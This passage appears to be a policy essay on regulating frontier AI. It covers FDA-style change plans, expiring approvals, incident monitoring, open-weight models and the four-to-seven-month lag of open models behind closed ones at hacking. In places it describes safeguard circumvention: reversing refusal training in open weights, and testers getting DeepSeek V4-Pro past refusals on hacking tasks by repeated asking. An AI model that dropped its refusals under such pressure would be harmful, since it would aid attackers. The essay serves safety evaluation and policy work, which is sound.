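A plan for a frontier model might let the developer add languages, cut running costs and strengthen refusals, as long as the model's scores on hacking and biology tests stayed within a few points of the last fully tested version. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for limiting in advance how much a given amount of further training will change a model, and doubt one will arrive soon. This is a strong objection to approving changes unseen, but it matters less for a plan like the FDA's, because the developer tests each new version before using it and doesn't have to predict the result.

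A bigger obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The imaging system's manufacturer can promise that it will do its one job at least as well as before, but a plan for a general-purpose model could only list what the model must not become able to do. Developers also want their models to get much better at programming, and a model that is better at finding faults in software is usually better at exploiting them. Advance plans would therefore suit modest updates, while a new generation of model would still need a full test.

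Someone must also have the power to require that test. The FDA's plans work because a manufacturer that makes changes outside its plan may need a new authorisation. AISI and its American counterpart have no such power, though either could agree with a developer on which updates the developer will submit for testing.

### Expiry dates and monitoring

Regression tests and change plans do not help when users find new ways to exploit a model that its developer has not changed. An approval that expired would require someone to test the model again. It might last six months, after which testers would repeat the hardest tests with the latest tools and a larger token budget.

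The EU has no approval that could expire, but its guidelines suggest that developers assess risk continuously and run more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the guidelines, a developer can also persuade the European Commission that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

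Expiry of approvals would do little for models that their developers replace within a few months, but it would matter more for a model built into hospital software, which might stay in use for years. It could also do harm if the hospital lost the model because the testers were running late. The law could extend the old approval for a month or two when the developer had applied on time and the testers caused the delay.

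Monitoring can detect a new danger much sooner than a test every six months. Britain's medicines regulator tried it in a pilot scheme called the AI Airlock. MedRegs' *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) reports that monitoring medical AI in use could reveal when doctors had begun to rely on it too much, for instance because they were tired or short of time. Testing the software alone would not have shown this change in the doctors' behaviour.

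The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Testers could use reports like these to decide when to retest. For example, they might bring the next full test forward after three similar attacks in a month. But incidents are reported only after they happen, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing where one failure could kill thousands of people.

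### Models that nobody can recall

All these remedies assume that the developer can still change or withdraw the model, which is not true of open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are public, the developer can never again monitor all use, ban users or repair safeguards. People with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

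A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anybody, and no company can alter or discontinue the model. Researchers can also do safety work that requires the weights.

Tests done before a model's weights are published must cover what other people could turn the model into. Testers should train away its refusals, train it further on hacking or biology, connect it to the best available tools and give it a large token budget. They could stop once they had spent as much as a well-funded criminal group might spend in a year. They should then leave a margin for better tools, because copies of the weights will still exist when those tools arrive. A result that justified selling access to a closed model, which its developer could later withdraw, might not justify publishing the weights.

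If a model does badly in safety tests before its weights are published, the developer can still offer it through its own servers, behind filters. After the weights are published, governments can only warn people and strengthen their defences.

### How much time a restriction buys

AISI measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

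The network result is weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The finding applies only to hacking and doesn't show how quickly open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Kimi K3, an open model from July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

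The gap may be smaller for an ordinary criminal than these figures suggest. CAISI notes that testers switched off the American closed models' safeguards for the Kimi K3 comparison, while the public versions have them on. Criminals who can't get past those safeguards may already find an open model more useful, and it may also cost them less. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on AISI's network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro is less capable than Opus.

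Suppose a government limits a new closed model to banks, hospitals and other defenders. If open models continue to lag closed ones by four to seven months, attackers will have an open model of similar ability after that time. The restriction will then do much less to stop them, but it will still keep the closed model from defenders who aren't on the list.

Reviews can shorten the time defenders have before open models catch up with a closed one. If open developers progress independently, a 30-day government review before any outside defender sees the closed model leaves defenders three to six months instead of four to seven. The loss would be smaller if open developers learn partly by training on closed models' answers, because the review would delay them too. Officials can also avoid some of the loss by starting to repair any faults the model finds during the review.

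A restriction is most useful when repairs start at the same time. A hospital that needs nine months to replace its software will probably still be exposed when an open model catches up, even if the government keeps the closed model off the market that whole time.
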